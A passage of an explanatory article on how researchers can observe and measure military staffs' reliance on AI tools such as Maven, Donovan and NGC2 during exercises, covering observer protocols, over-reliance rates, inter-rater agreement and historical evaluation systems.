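# Observing AI use in military exercises: embedded observers, logs and after-action data

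## Exercises, staffs, AI tools and what counts as reliance

A military exercise is a practice operation in which a unit or headquarters works through an invented war, usually against people or software playing the enemy. Armed forces hold exercises to train and to try out new equipment and procedures. That equipment now includes AI tools, mostly language models and the data platforms that host them. Many of the people who use these tools work on staffs, the groups of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander.

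Observers' notes, software logs and units' after-action reports all preserve some trace of AI use in exercises, but it is less clear what those traces show. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command-and-control exercises for several years, and that its true effect on human thinking and decisions remains unexplored. Studying that effect requires some knowledge of how a staff works and a definition of reliance strict enough for instances of it to be counted.

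### One order, from receipt to publication

US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process. The Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual that later doctrine has replaced, sets out seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing the order. Staffs issue three warning orders during the process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, uses the same sequence.

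Suppose a corps orders one of its divisions to seize the crossings over a river within three days. The division's operations officer alerts the staff, divides up the time and sends a warning order, a short early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing. The staff then begins mission analysis by reading the corps order and its annexes to work out what the division must do and under what limits, such as leaving a bridge intact or not crossing a line before dawn. It also collects facts about terrain, enemy and supplies, and marks what it is only assuming. Once the commander approves a restated mission, the staff sends another warning order.

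The staff then sketches two or three courses of action, or candidate plans for the crossing, and tests each in a wargame that works through the unit's move, the enemy's likely reaction and the unit's response. It compares the results and recommends one plan. A former observer coach/trainer, the US Army's term for its exercise observers, describes the next steps in *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018). The operations officer briefs the commander while the section heads hope the commander won't demand a new plan. Once the commander approves, the staff sends out the last warning order, though good subordinate units have already begun their own planning. The operations officer writes the base order and the rest of the staff drafts the annexes.

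People act on a plan well before it is finished, so an AI tool's mistakes can spread furthest when they come early. Suppose a language model summarises the corps order and gives a bridge's load limit as 70 tonnes instead of the 50 in the annex. An officer copies the figure into the mission analysis, it goes out in the next warning order, and a tank battalion uses it to choose its route. By the time the full order appears, several people have handled the number, and the last of them may not know that a machine produced it. An account in War on the Rocks of planning teams with an AI tool found, from surveys and the vendor's usage rates, that members were far more likely to use it early, especially in mission analysis.

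### Kinds of exercise and who is present

The people an exercise is meant to train are the training audience. Exercise control runs the scenario, feeds in events and plays the headquarters and units that the audience needs to talk to but that are not really there. An opposing force plays the enemy. Observers watch and record. Where software is new, engineers from the company that makes it are often there as well. The usual cast looks like this:

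| Type of exercise | Training audience | Control and enemy | Observers | Vendor engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-post exercise | A headquarters, working as in war while the fighting is simulated | Control staff run the simulation and play the enemy through it | Outside trainers, or officers from a higher headquarters | Present when the software is new |
| Joint exercise | Headquarters from several services, often with allies | A large control group; the enemy may be simulated or live | Teams from the services and the sponsoring command | Common when the exercise doubles as an experiment |
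| Combat training center rotation | A brigade or larger unit, with its troops in the field | The center runs the scenario and supplies a dedicated opposing force | The center's observer coach/trainers | Present when the rotation includes a test |
| Staff-college planning exercise | Students in staff groups | Instructors set the problem; students, instructors or software play the enemy | Instructors, who also teach and grade | Usually none |

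Real events do not always fit one row, and exercises with nearly the same name can differ in kind. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Sting 3* describes the 4th Infantry Division's Ivy Sting 3 of April 2024 as a week-long command-post exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, to prepare staff sections for a later live-fire exercise. The Ivy Sting III of December 2025 belonged to a different series, which focused on testing new command software, and in it artillery crews in the field took fire missions from division headquarters. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, described such events as exercises mixed with experimentation in a panel reported in *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026).

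Mixing training with experimentation changes what an observer is seeing. When an officer struggles with a tool, that is a lesson for the officer in a training event, but in an experiment it is a fault report, and the vendor may fix the fault overnight. A photograph by Edwards (2026), in *Lightning Surge*, shows an officer discussing AI with an industry technician at a 25th Infantry Division exercise in Hawaii. The planning-software company Onebrief reports in *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* that its engineers stayed on site throughout one 4th Infantry Division exercise and refined the product as users commented. The tool therefore changes somewhat during such an exercise, and the staff has help that most headquarters will not have in a war.

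### The tools

**Maven Smart System** is a data platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as a single map-based interface for intelligence from many sources. US Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video, people check the labels, and users can compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike. Language-model tools answer questions about uploaded documents and let units build their own assistants.

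Those language tools ran on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. A 2025 exercise and a late-2026 exercise that both used Maven may therefore have run on different models, and a record that gives only the platform's name will not show which model was used.

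Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All the US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, and the Pentagon is extending it from intelligence and operations into logistics, readiness and budgeting. Some NATO allies use it too. The Army is writing an eight-hour operator course and adding Maven to its staff-college curriculum, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026).

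**Donovan** is a language-model platform that the company Scale AI launched in 2023 for defence and intelligence users. A planner can load reports and orders into it and ask questions about them in plain language. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps was an early user, on a classified network. Public figures don't make clear how many staffs use it in late 2026.

**GenAI.mil** is the Pentagon's general-purpose chatbot site. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, when it counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). Three weeks later, an official said the site had had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

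Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that replaces separate programs for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared body of data, on which many companies' applications run. In the Ivy Sting exercises, AI models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to fire; for staffs, the aim is to cut the time they spend sifting and organising data (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

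NGC2 has so far reached far fewer people than the others. Two divisions, the 4th and the 25th, worked with the prototype from September 2025. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a May 2026 exercise in which the 4th used it across two brigades. In July the division took the system to Fort Irwin, California, against a dedicated opposing force. Its commander called the system "functional but not optimized" there, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), a release that otherwise announced the system was ready to scale. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army was delivering NGC2 to I Corps, which oversees troops across the Indo-Pacific, and paying nine companies, including Onebrief, $93.6 million for a year's work on applications. The corps hopes to have the system throughout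 the formation by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander said the pace depends on resources he does not control, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026).

### Access, use, trust and reliance

It is tempting to read totals like these as a measure of how far staffs depend on AI, but they measure something weaker.

Access means that a person could open the tool, so evidence of access does not show that anyone logged in. When GenAI.mil launched, the defence secretary told the whole department in an email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, that it was live on the desktops of all personnel. The Marine Corps widened access to Maven on 1 October 2026, when a new licence let authorised staff at every echelon of the listed commands get accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

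Use means that someone logged in and asked for something. Use of GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026. But DefenseScoop (2026) describes the site's purpose as reducing drudge work, and its example is a contracting officer, so operational planning could be a small part of that use.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Walker reports that Brigadier General Antwan Dunmyer, who directs the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, said his biggest insight from watching the two NGC2 divisions was increased confidence in the staff. That may well be true, but it does not show what the staffs did when the software was wrong.

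Reliance means acting on an AI output in staff work, and it does not always match trust. An officer may doubt a summary but paste it into the warning order because the order is due in ten minutes. Another may rate the tool as excellent in a survey but then take every figure from the original annex.

### The two-by-two table

A staff relies on an AI tool well when it uses the outputs that are right and leaves the ones that are wrong. Reliance is therefore not a fault in itself, and a staff that ignores a good tool wastes it. Judging reliance requires knowing whether each output was right and whether the staff used it. The table below shows both for an imaginary staff that received 50 outputs during an exercise.

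| | Staff used it | Staff did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 | 10 |
| **Output right** | 30 | 10 (under-reliance) | 40 |

Two rates come out of it:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs used ÷ all wrong outputs. Here that is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs not used ÷ all right outputs. Here that is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

This staff used 36 outputs. Suppose a neighbouring headquarters with the same tool also used 36, all of them correct. Its over-reliance rate would be zero and its under-reliance rate would be 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. The two usage counts are the same, even though the first staff put six errors into its plans and the second put in none.

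The denominators are easy to get wrong. Dividing the 6 wrong outputs used by all 36 outputs used gives 17%, the share of the outputs the staff used that were wrong. That figure is useful, but it falls whenever the tool improves, even if the staff is no better at catching mistakes. The over-reliance rate measures only how well the staff catches mistakes.

The 60% figure also rests on few cases. With ten wrong outputs, its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 31% to 83%. Even this range assumes that the ten cases are independent, and they aren't, because the same tired people handled them. Better tools make the problem worse because they produce fewer errors to count.

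### What an observer has to capture

To put one output in its cell, somebody has to record:

- the output itself, with the time, the request that produced it and the version of the model;
- the documents or data the tool had to work from;
- who saw the output, and whether anyone checked it and against what;
- what ended up in the staff's own product, including any edits;
- an independent verdict on whether the output was right, which is the ground truth.

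An observer in the room can watch staff check an AI tool's output and hear them discuss it, while stored logs can supply the exact wording. Judging whether the output was correct usually requires other sources. Exercise control knows where the simulated enemy is, and anyone can compare a summary with the corps order. A report that correctly placed an enemy battalion at six in the morning is still correct if the battalion moved at nine, so reports need to be compared with the situation at the time they describe.

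Some outputs do not fit the table because, unlike a load limit, they are not simply right or wrong. A course of action is better or worse, depending partly on what the enemy does. Researchers can score the factual claims in a plan or ask experts to grade plans without knowing who or what wrote them, but they have to choose beforehand. They also have to decide what counts as one output (a page, a paragraph or a single claim) and whether rewriting half a paragraph counts as using it. Two teams that choose differently could watch the same staff and publish quite different rates.

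Published accounts of exercises often lack these facts even when they include many numbers. In November 2025, 32 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College tested courses of action with an AI wargame that students and instructors had built. According to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, they completed nine turns in a day, compared with an average of about two in a dice-driven game. Each turn took about 20 minutes and produced about a page and a half of output. The students had two hours of instruction beforehand, which covered overriding the tool, and they reviewed its output. Hauck doesn't report how many outputs were wrong or how many the students overrode, so neither rate can be calculated from the account. The best-known figure from the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 has the same gap. An assessment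 quoted by CSIS found that roughly 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. That is a very large gain in output per person, but it doesn't show how many bad nominations the 20 let through.

A laboratory study would fill the table more easily. It can give every participant the same hundred cases, plant errors in known places and vary one condition at a time. But it has trouble reproducing a staff. In an exercise, the officer who accepts the wrong load limit hands it to someone else, who may catch it or may assume that a colleague already checked. Rank, bad radio links and a third night without much sleep also affect whether the error is caught. Subordinate units act on the warning order, and the opposing force exploits a bad route. An exercise can show whether an error was caught at the first desk or reached the tank battalion, and which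 person or procedure stopped it.

Researchers have less control in an exercise than in a laboratory. Exercises rarely run twice under the same conditions, the vendor may change the software halfway through, and a lost battle has many possible causes besides a bad summary. Exercise control can make up for some of this by planting a few known errors in the material the tool reads, if the commander whose staff is training allows it.

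## What embedded observers record

In a division's main command post, a dozen conversations may run at once and several people may have an AI tool open, so an observer can write down only a fraction of what happens. An observation protocol is a set of written rules, agreed in advance, for what observers record, when, from where and in what terms. Observers who work without one tend to note whatever strikes them, which makes them more likely to record a dramatic mistake than the many figures that staff copied correctly.

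### One episode, and how to catch it

Observers can count AI use in episodes. An episode starts when someone makes a request to a tool or when an unrequested output appears on someone's screen. It ends when the staff uses the output, rejects it, or finishes the planning step without doing either. If an officer asks for a bridge's load limit, dislikes the wording and asks again, that counts as one episode with two requests. A question about fuel ten minutes later starts another. These boundaries are partly arbitrary, but every observer has to use the same ones because the denominators for the over-reliance and under-reliance rates come from the episode counts.

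The Army has a precedent in the Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES), which its research institute for the behavioral sciences applied to seventeen division exercises and one corps exercise in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Halpin (1996), in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)*, explains that analysts picked a decision out of the observers' notes and worked backward and forward from it. They checked what information the decision maker had and whether it was right, then how long the order took to appear and whether it matched the decision. An analyst can trace an AI output the same way, back to the annex it came from and forward to the tank battalion that acted on it.

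Observers can sample by event or by time. With event sampling, the observer starts a new sheet whenever an episode begins. With time sampling, the observer looks up at fixed intervals and notes who is using what. Time sampling is less tiring and gives a fair estimate of how much of the day people spend using AI tools, but it misses short uses. An observer who looks up every 15 minutes has a one-in-three chance of catching a five-minute episode and a one-in-thirty chance of catching a thirty-second request. Copying a wrong number takes seconds, so a study of reliance has to depend mainly on event sampling. ACCES observers used both methods. They wrote down every relevant exchange of information as it happened, and at set times they copied the unit positions posted on the maps.

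Exercise control can also tell observers when to look. McCluskey, Fowlkes and colleagues developed TRACE, a set of checklists that observers used to score staff teams in field exercises that followed a time-ordered list of events. If an order with a tricky annex is due at ten past four, an observer can be at the right desk by four. But an observer who knows what is coming may stare at the officer about to handle it.

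The sample coding sheet below borrows from the ACCES form for decisions, which had spaces for what prompted a decision, when the staff noticed it, who made the decision and which units it affected. The entries continue the invented bridge example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Episode, observer, post | 031; observer B; plans section, division main command post |
| Start and end | Day 2, 04:12 to 04:31 |
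| Planning step | Mission analysis |
| Tool and model version | Language model on the division's data platform; version copied from the screen |
| What prompted the request | Planner needs the crossing limits for the next warning order |
| Request | Summarise the bridge restrictions in the corps order |
| Output | Load limit of 70 tonnes |
| Who saw it | The planner; an engineer officer looked on |
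| Checked against another source? (yes / no / could not see) | No |
| If checked: source and minutes spent | None |
| What the staff did (used unchanged / edited / rejected / set aside) | Used unchanged |
| Where the output went | Warning order, sent at 04:31 |
| Basis for these entries (saw / heard / told afterwards) | Saw the screen; heard the planner read the figure aloud |
| Did an observer or trainer step in? | No |
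| Interview at 04:50 | Planner assumed the tool had copied the figure from the annex |
| Ground truth, entered later by another person | Annex gives 50 tonnes; output wrong |
| Result | Over-reliance |

Observers need "could not see" as a separate answer, or they will enter "no" for every check that happened out of their view. "Checked" also needs a definition, which could be that a person opened a source other than the tool and compared the figure. Asking the tool whether it is sure would not count. Someone other than the observer enters whether the figure was correct, because an observer who already knows it is wrong may judge a planner's two-second glance at the annex more harshly.

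The sheet departs from its model on one point. Halpin's observers measured whether an order matched the commander's decision, but ACCES had no measure of how the staff had made sure that it did. The method matters a great deal for AI use, because a correct figure looks the same in the finished order whether three people verified it or nobody read it.

For the interview entry, the observer asks the officer two or three questions in the first lull after the decision. Open questions work best, such as where the figure came from and why the officer thought it was good enough to send. Asking "Did you check it?" encourages the officer to say yes and also teaches them to check next time. People tidy up their reasons afterwards, so the observer records the answer on a separate line and never overwrites the original observation.

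Halpin also argues that armies have few accepted standards for a good headquarters, so an evaluator should compare a new system with the old one. Observers of AI use could do this by filling in the same sheet for figures from a colleague or a spreadsheet. If planners check a load limit from a captain no more often than one from a chatbot, the problem is how the staff handles numbers, and removing the chatbot would not fix it.

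### When two observers disagree

Whether a glance at the annex was a check is a judgement, and two observers may judge it differently. The usual test is to have both code the same episodes independently and then compare their sheets. Suppose they code 100 episodes like this:

| | B: checked | B: not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: checked** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A: not checked** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
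| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 episodes out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them says "checked" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they were coding with their eyes shut. Both would say "checked" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of episodes and "not checked" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

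κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, or about 0.38.

These observers' kappa was a little over a third, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed least on unchecked outputs, which are the ones a study of over-reliance needs. At least one of them coded "not checked" in 30 episodes, and they agreed on only 10 of those.

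Kappa also depends on how common each code is. If the same two people had agreed on 40 checked and 40 unchecked episodes, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. A high kappa shows only that observers are consistent, because two people who both mistake a glance for a check will still agree. Researchers can raise a low kappa by tightening the definition, having observers practise on recorded examples and coding again, preferably before the exercise starts.

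### Posts and shifts

Pairs of observers were already part of the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT), which the contractor Defense Systems, Inc. developed for two US defence agencies in the early 1980s. The agencies wanted to know how small a headquarters could be and still survive a nuclear attack and do its work, so they needed a way to measure effectiveness. HEAT's designers treated a headquarters as a control system that monitors its surroundings, makes plans and corrects them, and judged it mainly by whether its plans stayed in force as long as intended. They defined 141 measures and specified two observers for each staff cell under study, plus at least one who moved between cells.

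*A Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) Evaluation of Headquarters Military Airlift Command* (Buettner, 1985) describes how a trial of the method failed during Powder River, a command-post exercise in October 1985. The observers sat with the headquarters' crisis action team, but learned during the main collection effort that the real planning went on in a different cell. No observer was present for the only change to a plan during the exercise, because a headquarters representative had told them to expect a quiet period. They also had no ground truth, since no forces were moving. They could fill in only three of the ten score sheets in any detail, and on one of those every plan got the top mark because none of the plans they had watched had changed.

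Buettner blames too little time spent learning how the headquarters worked. Observers of AI use could easily make the same mistake. If they rely on an organisation chart, they will go to the section that owns the AI tool, while the heaviest user may be a captain in logistics. It would be worth spending a day before the exercise walking around and asking people who they go to when they need an answer quickly.

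The same contractor did the early work on ACCES, which addressed both of HEAT's failures at Powder River. One extra data collector sat at the simulation centre and recorded the units' actual positions. The others kept fixed posts for the whole exercise, working shifts of about twelve and a half hours that included 10 to 15 minutes at each end for handover. Each application of ACCES needed 16 to 20 people. Volunteers from Army agencies and contractors supplemented a core of contract and institute staff. Many of the collectors had very little experience at division level, so two days of preparation covered tactics as well as the forms. After the exercise, everyone typically stayed for two more days to sort the notes.

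A team of 16 to 20 observers working two shifts can fill eight to ten positions at a time. The ACCES log sheet had tick-boxes for four kinds of command post and seven kinds of staff section, so even a team of this size left many desks unobserved. Halpin acknowledges that data collectors "can never hope to obtain more than a sample" of what a headquarters knows and discusses.

The sample could still reveal problems. *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991* covers a five-day exercise with a division headquarters and three brigade headquarters. According to Halpin's summary, the staffs left supply and support out of their assessments of their own side more than 60% of the time, and some of the incomplete assessments led to confusion over which units were in reserve. Only an observer in the room could connect the omission with the confusion. But analysts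 could not calculate most of the measures until several days after an exercise, too late for a unit that wanted feedback before going home. ACCES also failed outright once, in a test of an intelligence system, when the organisers kept changing the test's scope in the final weeks. Late changes could cause the same failure in exercises that also serve as software experiments.

Electronic instruments can do part of the observers' work. The Army fitted the National Training Center at Fort Irwin with equipment that tracks vehicles and simulated fire. Researchers can use such data as ground truth about the battle, though it does not show how a staff arrived at its plan.

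Headquarters now split into small, scattered command posts to survive attack. A language model's summary may appear on a screen in one vehicle and be used in an order written in another, thirty kilometres away. Observers at both ends need synchronised clocks and a shared episode number to match their records. If there are too few observers to cover both ends, they should probably be placed in the plans section and at the desk that releases orders, because most of the important figures pass through one or the other.

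### Planning aids before chatbots

Researchers were watching officers use AI planning tools more than twenty years ago. One tool, CADET, expanded a commander's rough course of action into a detailed schedule of tasks, movements, supplies and expected losses. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a three-day trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, of a set of tools that included CADET. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels trained for four hours, then split into two groups of four. On the second day, one group planned by hand and the other with the software, and on the third they swapped. Observers timed the work. A later paper, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), gives two teams of eight officers, but the 2002 figure is probably right because that account is more detailed and was written much closer to the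 event.

The officers edited only 10 to 15% of the entries in the software's schedule. Rasch and colleagues take this as a sign that the users agreed with the rest, but they also report that the users had difficulty understanding the schedule, which was unusually large and detailed. An officer might leave an entry unedited after reading and approving it, or because they could not follow it, and the edit rate does not distinguish these cases. Observers with an episode sheet could have noted which entries the officers examined. The same ambiguity affects any current study that treats acceptance of an AI draft as approval.

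Rasch and colleagues do not claim that their results are statistically valid. They had few runs, they could not control for personalities, and because of the swap, one group used the software two days after being trained on it.

Kott and colleagues also describe a separate test of plan quality that handled the lack of a single right answer well. Nine judges, most of them serving Army and Marine officers, graded plans made by people and plans made with CADET without knowing which were which. The experimenters restyled some plans of each kind to look like the other kind. The software's plans averaged 4.2 on a ten-point scale, and the human plans averaged 4.4. The standard deviation was about 2, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

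DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, paid for a larger series of wargames between 2004 and 2006 to test RAID, a program that estimated where hidden enemy fighters were in a city and what they would do next. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes experiments held about every six months, each with 20 to 30 two-hour games. The commander had four human assistants in half the games and RAID instead in the other half. The opposing players did not know which they were facing, and they said in exit interviews that they had been unable to tell.

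A data-collection cell of three to six people recorded discussions, orders, casualties and true positions. The human assistants entered new estimates of the enemy about every 15 minutes, while the software logged RAID's estimates for every minute. To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around each guessed position and widened the circles until they held half of the real positions. The radius needed was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, compared with 115 metres for the assistants' estimates. The measure is careful, but some of the gap may come from the recording itself, because only the assistants had to stop and turn their thinking into entries on a form.

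Better estimates produced only slightly better results. In the first two experiments, described in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006), the same commander played each scenario once with RAID and once with the staff, several days apart. The researchers excluded a few pairs in which they thought the comparison was contaminated. The RAID side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, RAID would still win at least 11 of 18 about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

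RAID's commanders also had to follow its general recommendations, departing from them only as needed to carry them out. This rule made sense for testing the quality of the advice, but it means that the games, though carefully recorded, provide no evidence on whether commanders would have chosen to follow the advice or noticed when it was bad.

### The War College games of 2025

Three events at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania bear more directly on reliance, because the players could decide for themselves what to do with an AI tool's output. All three events used a tool called Donovan.

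In late May 2025 the college's wargamers used Donovan in a week-long operational game at the Secret level, a classification that restricts what they can publish. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables worse, and it did not retain earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. They add that these shortcomings remained partly because the programme that funded the licences could not pay for fixes.

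These findings describe the tool, and Wilcox and Pfaff do not report how many wrong movement times the players received or how many went into a plan. Both counts would have been fairly easy to make, since anyone with a map and a march table can work out the correct times. The findings also become outdated quickly. Donovan was running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by the July game, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has since advanced.

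On 1 July, students in the Army strategists' basic course had to propose a US policy for a crisis in which China had launched a cyberattack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. They also report that neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, although the lead facilitator thought it plainly relevant and remarked that students had been leaving it out since it faded from the news.

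Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from Donovan's omission of Taiwan that generative AI cannot infer something absent from its prompt and training. One omission by one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the article does not say whether anyone asked Donovan what the group might have overlooked. An observer's record of the requests would have shown whether anyone did. The AI's milder proposal got less attention but bears more directly on reliance, because the students saw it and settled on something very different.

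The opposite happened on 18 July, when officers on a course for theater army staffs were playing a game set in the Pacific. The wargamers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. When the team got permission, it immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people's thinking stays close to a first proposal even when they have reason to abandon it. About thirty minutes into play the team realised that the plan could not work, but one member still deferred to Donovan and said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

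This is the clearest published case of a staff relying on a wrong AI plan in an exercise. A log might have recorded the request, the plan and a later revision, but probably not the remark or the fact that someone kept defending the output after colleagues had found the flaw.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", which is fair. The game of 18 July adds one case to the two-by-two table, a wrong output that a team used. They do not say how many other outputs the team received that day, how many were wrong, how many the players rejected, or how a team without Donovan fared. People also anchor on one another's first ideas, so a colonel's hasty sketch might have influenced the team for just as long.

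A systematic protocol would have required a sheet for every request to Donovan, including routine ones. An expert outside the game would have checked the resource figures as each plan appeared, so that the record would show both when the flaw became visible and when somebody raised it. For comparison, a second team would have received an equally flawed plan from a human planner. An observer would have asked the member who defended the plan, soon afterwards, what they had meant. The remark may have expressed blind faith or a reasonable guess that the software had already checked the resources, or it may have been a joke.

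The protocol would also have guarded against the effect of observers' expectations. In a May 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Wilcox and a colleague, William Barry, wrote that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, would probably lead people to accept AI solutions, especially under the stress of combat. Two months later the college's researchers saw it happen. They may well have been right, but people notice what they expect more readily, and Wilcox is an author of all the accounts discussed here. It would have helped if a second observer who did not know the hypothesis had coded the same episodes.

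Teachers elsewhere were more positive. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) on the staff college's AI wargame of November 2025 says that AI "fostered deeper doctrinal application among novice planners". The tasks and players were different, so the two accounts could both be accurate, but without a common coding sheet it is hard to tell why the results differed. *Agentic Warfare*, published by Donovan's maker, Scale AI, similarly describes experiments with AI in wargames across the field as "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and short of comparative evidence. Scale AI would gain from more experiments, but the evidence supports its criticism.

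### Silent screens, watched staffs and observers who coach

Even with a good protocol, observers miss AI use that happens silently. An officer can ask a chatbot a question, read the answer and type a figure into the order without telling anyone. Observers pick up the AI use that people talk about, and people probably talk more about outputs that surprise or annoy them. The behaviour most likely to let an error through, copying an output without comment, is therefore the least likely to appear in the notes. Observers can sit where they can see screens, ask where figures in a finished order came from, and record how often they could not see. Only logs, or an estimate of what observers missed, can narrow the gap that remains.

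People also behave differently when someone is watching them. A planner who notices that an observer takes notes whenever she opens the annex may open it more often, in which case observed rates of over-reliance are likely to be too low. The 18 July case is more worrying because it happened in front of researchers. Observed rates can also be too high if officers use a new tool more than they normally would because they think the visitors came to see it.

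Observers may change how a staff behaves. The usual reply is that staffs get used to them, which is plausible in a five-day exercise where the same person sits in the same corner every night and everyone is busy, but less so in a two-hour game. A broad log also helps. ACCES observers wrote down all kinds of information exchange, so nobody could easily guess which kind mattered. The strongest check is to use the software's own logs to compare a section's behavior with and without an observer present.

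The US Army's observer coach/trainers also coach the staffs they observe, which can distort the record. Suppose a planner relies on an AI output that would send a tank battalion over a bridge that cannot carry it. A coach who notices will often say something, perhaps only "Where did you get that number?" The planner then opens the annex, finds the 50-tonne limit and corrects the order. The record now shows that the staff checked an AI output and caught an error, although it would have missed the error without the coach's question. Better coaching therefore makes the record overstate how well the staff checks AI output.

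The observers' coaching role also affects what they record. They are preparing an after-action review, so they look for a few events the unit can learn from and are less likely to note uneventful checks. Even when their notes are excellent evidence that something happened, they can be a poor basis for estimating how often. Units may also hide shortcuts from anyone whose opinion might reach the commander.

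There is still a good case for using coaches as observers. They know what a bad load limit looks like, which a civilian researcher may not, and units already let them into the room. The exercise exists to train the unit, so letting it fail to get cleaner data would be hard to justify to the people being trained. Banning coaches from commenting on AI outputs would also make the exercise less like normal training, where someone usually does.

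ACCES offers a workable compromise. Its data collectors worked beside the Army's own training team and met with it beforehand, but their task was to record. Halpin stresses that ACCES did not pass or fail a headquarters, which must have made its observers easier to accept. The separation was incomplete, since an experienced analyst could pass on insights during the exercise. For AI use, a silent research observer could sit with the staff while the coach worked as usual. The coach would note the time and wording of every prompt given to the staff about an AI output, and the researcher would code what the staff had done up to that moment. If an order had already gone out with the wrong figure, the episode would count as over-reliance even if the coach had it corrected five minutes later. If the coach spoke before the staff had decided, the researcher would mark the outcome as unknown and exclude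 it from both rates. With an active coach, that could remove many of the most interesting cases.

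## What system logs show and miss

Software can record a request that an observer across the room misses. If a planner asks a chatbot for a bridge's load limit and pastes the answer into a warning order, the server may record her question, the answer and the time she copied it, to the second. It won't record whether she opened the paper annex on her desk. How much of her use of the chatbot an analyst can reconstruct depends on what the tool's owner chose to record.

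### Counts, content and traces

A usage count is a tally of users, sessions or prompts, without their content. A content log stores what someone asked, what the tool answered and what the user did next. A trace record tracks a passage from the tool through later drafts to the published order.

| Field | Usage count | Content log | Trace record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or role | An account number, to avoid counting people twice | The person and the job they were doing | Everyone who handled the passage |
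| Time | Log-in or request | Request, answer and next action | Every step up to the order's release |
| Prompt | Number only | Full text | Full text |
| Answer | Not needed | Full text and model version | Full text, with an identifier that stays with the passage |
| Sources retrieved | Not needed | Documents the tool read | The same, with the version of each document |
| Edits | Not needed | Changes made inside the tool | Changes in every later draft |
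| Export | Not needed | Copying, downloading or sending | The paragraph of the order where the passage ended up |

A U.S. Army memo on business systems (2025) describes event logs as raw data that ties each action in an application to a specific persona, whether a person or software took it. The memo warns that such data can overwhelm anyone who lacks the context to read it. On a staff, that context includes the duty roster. A log may show that a captain asked about a bridge but not that she was standing in for the engineer that night.

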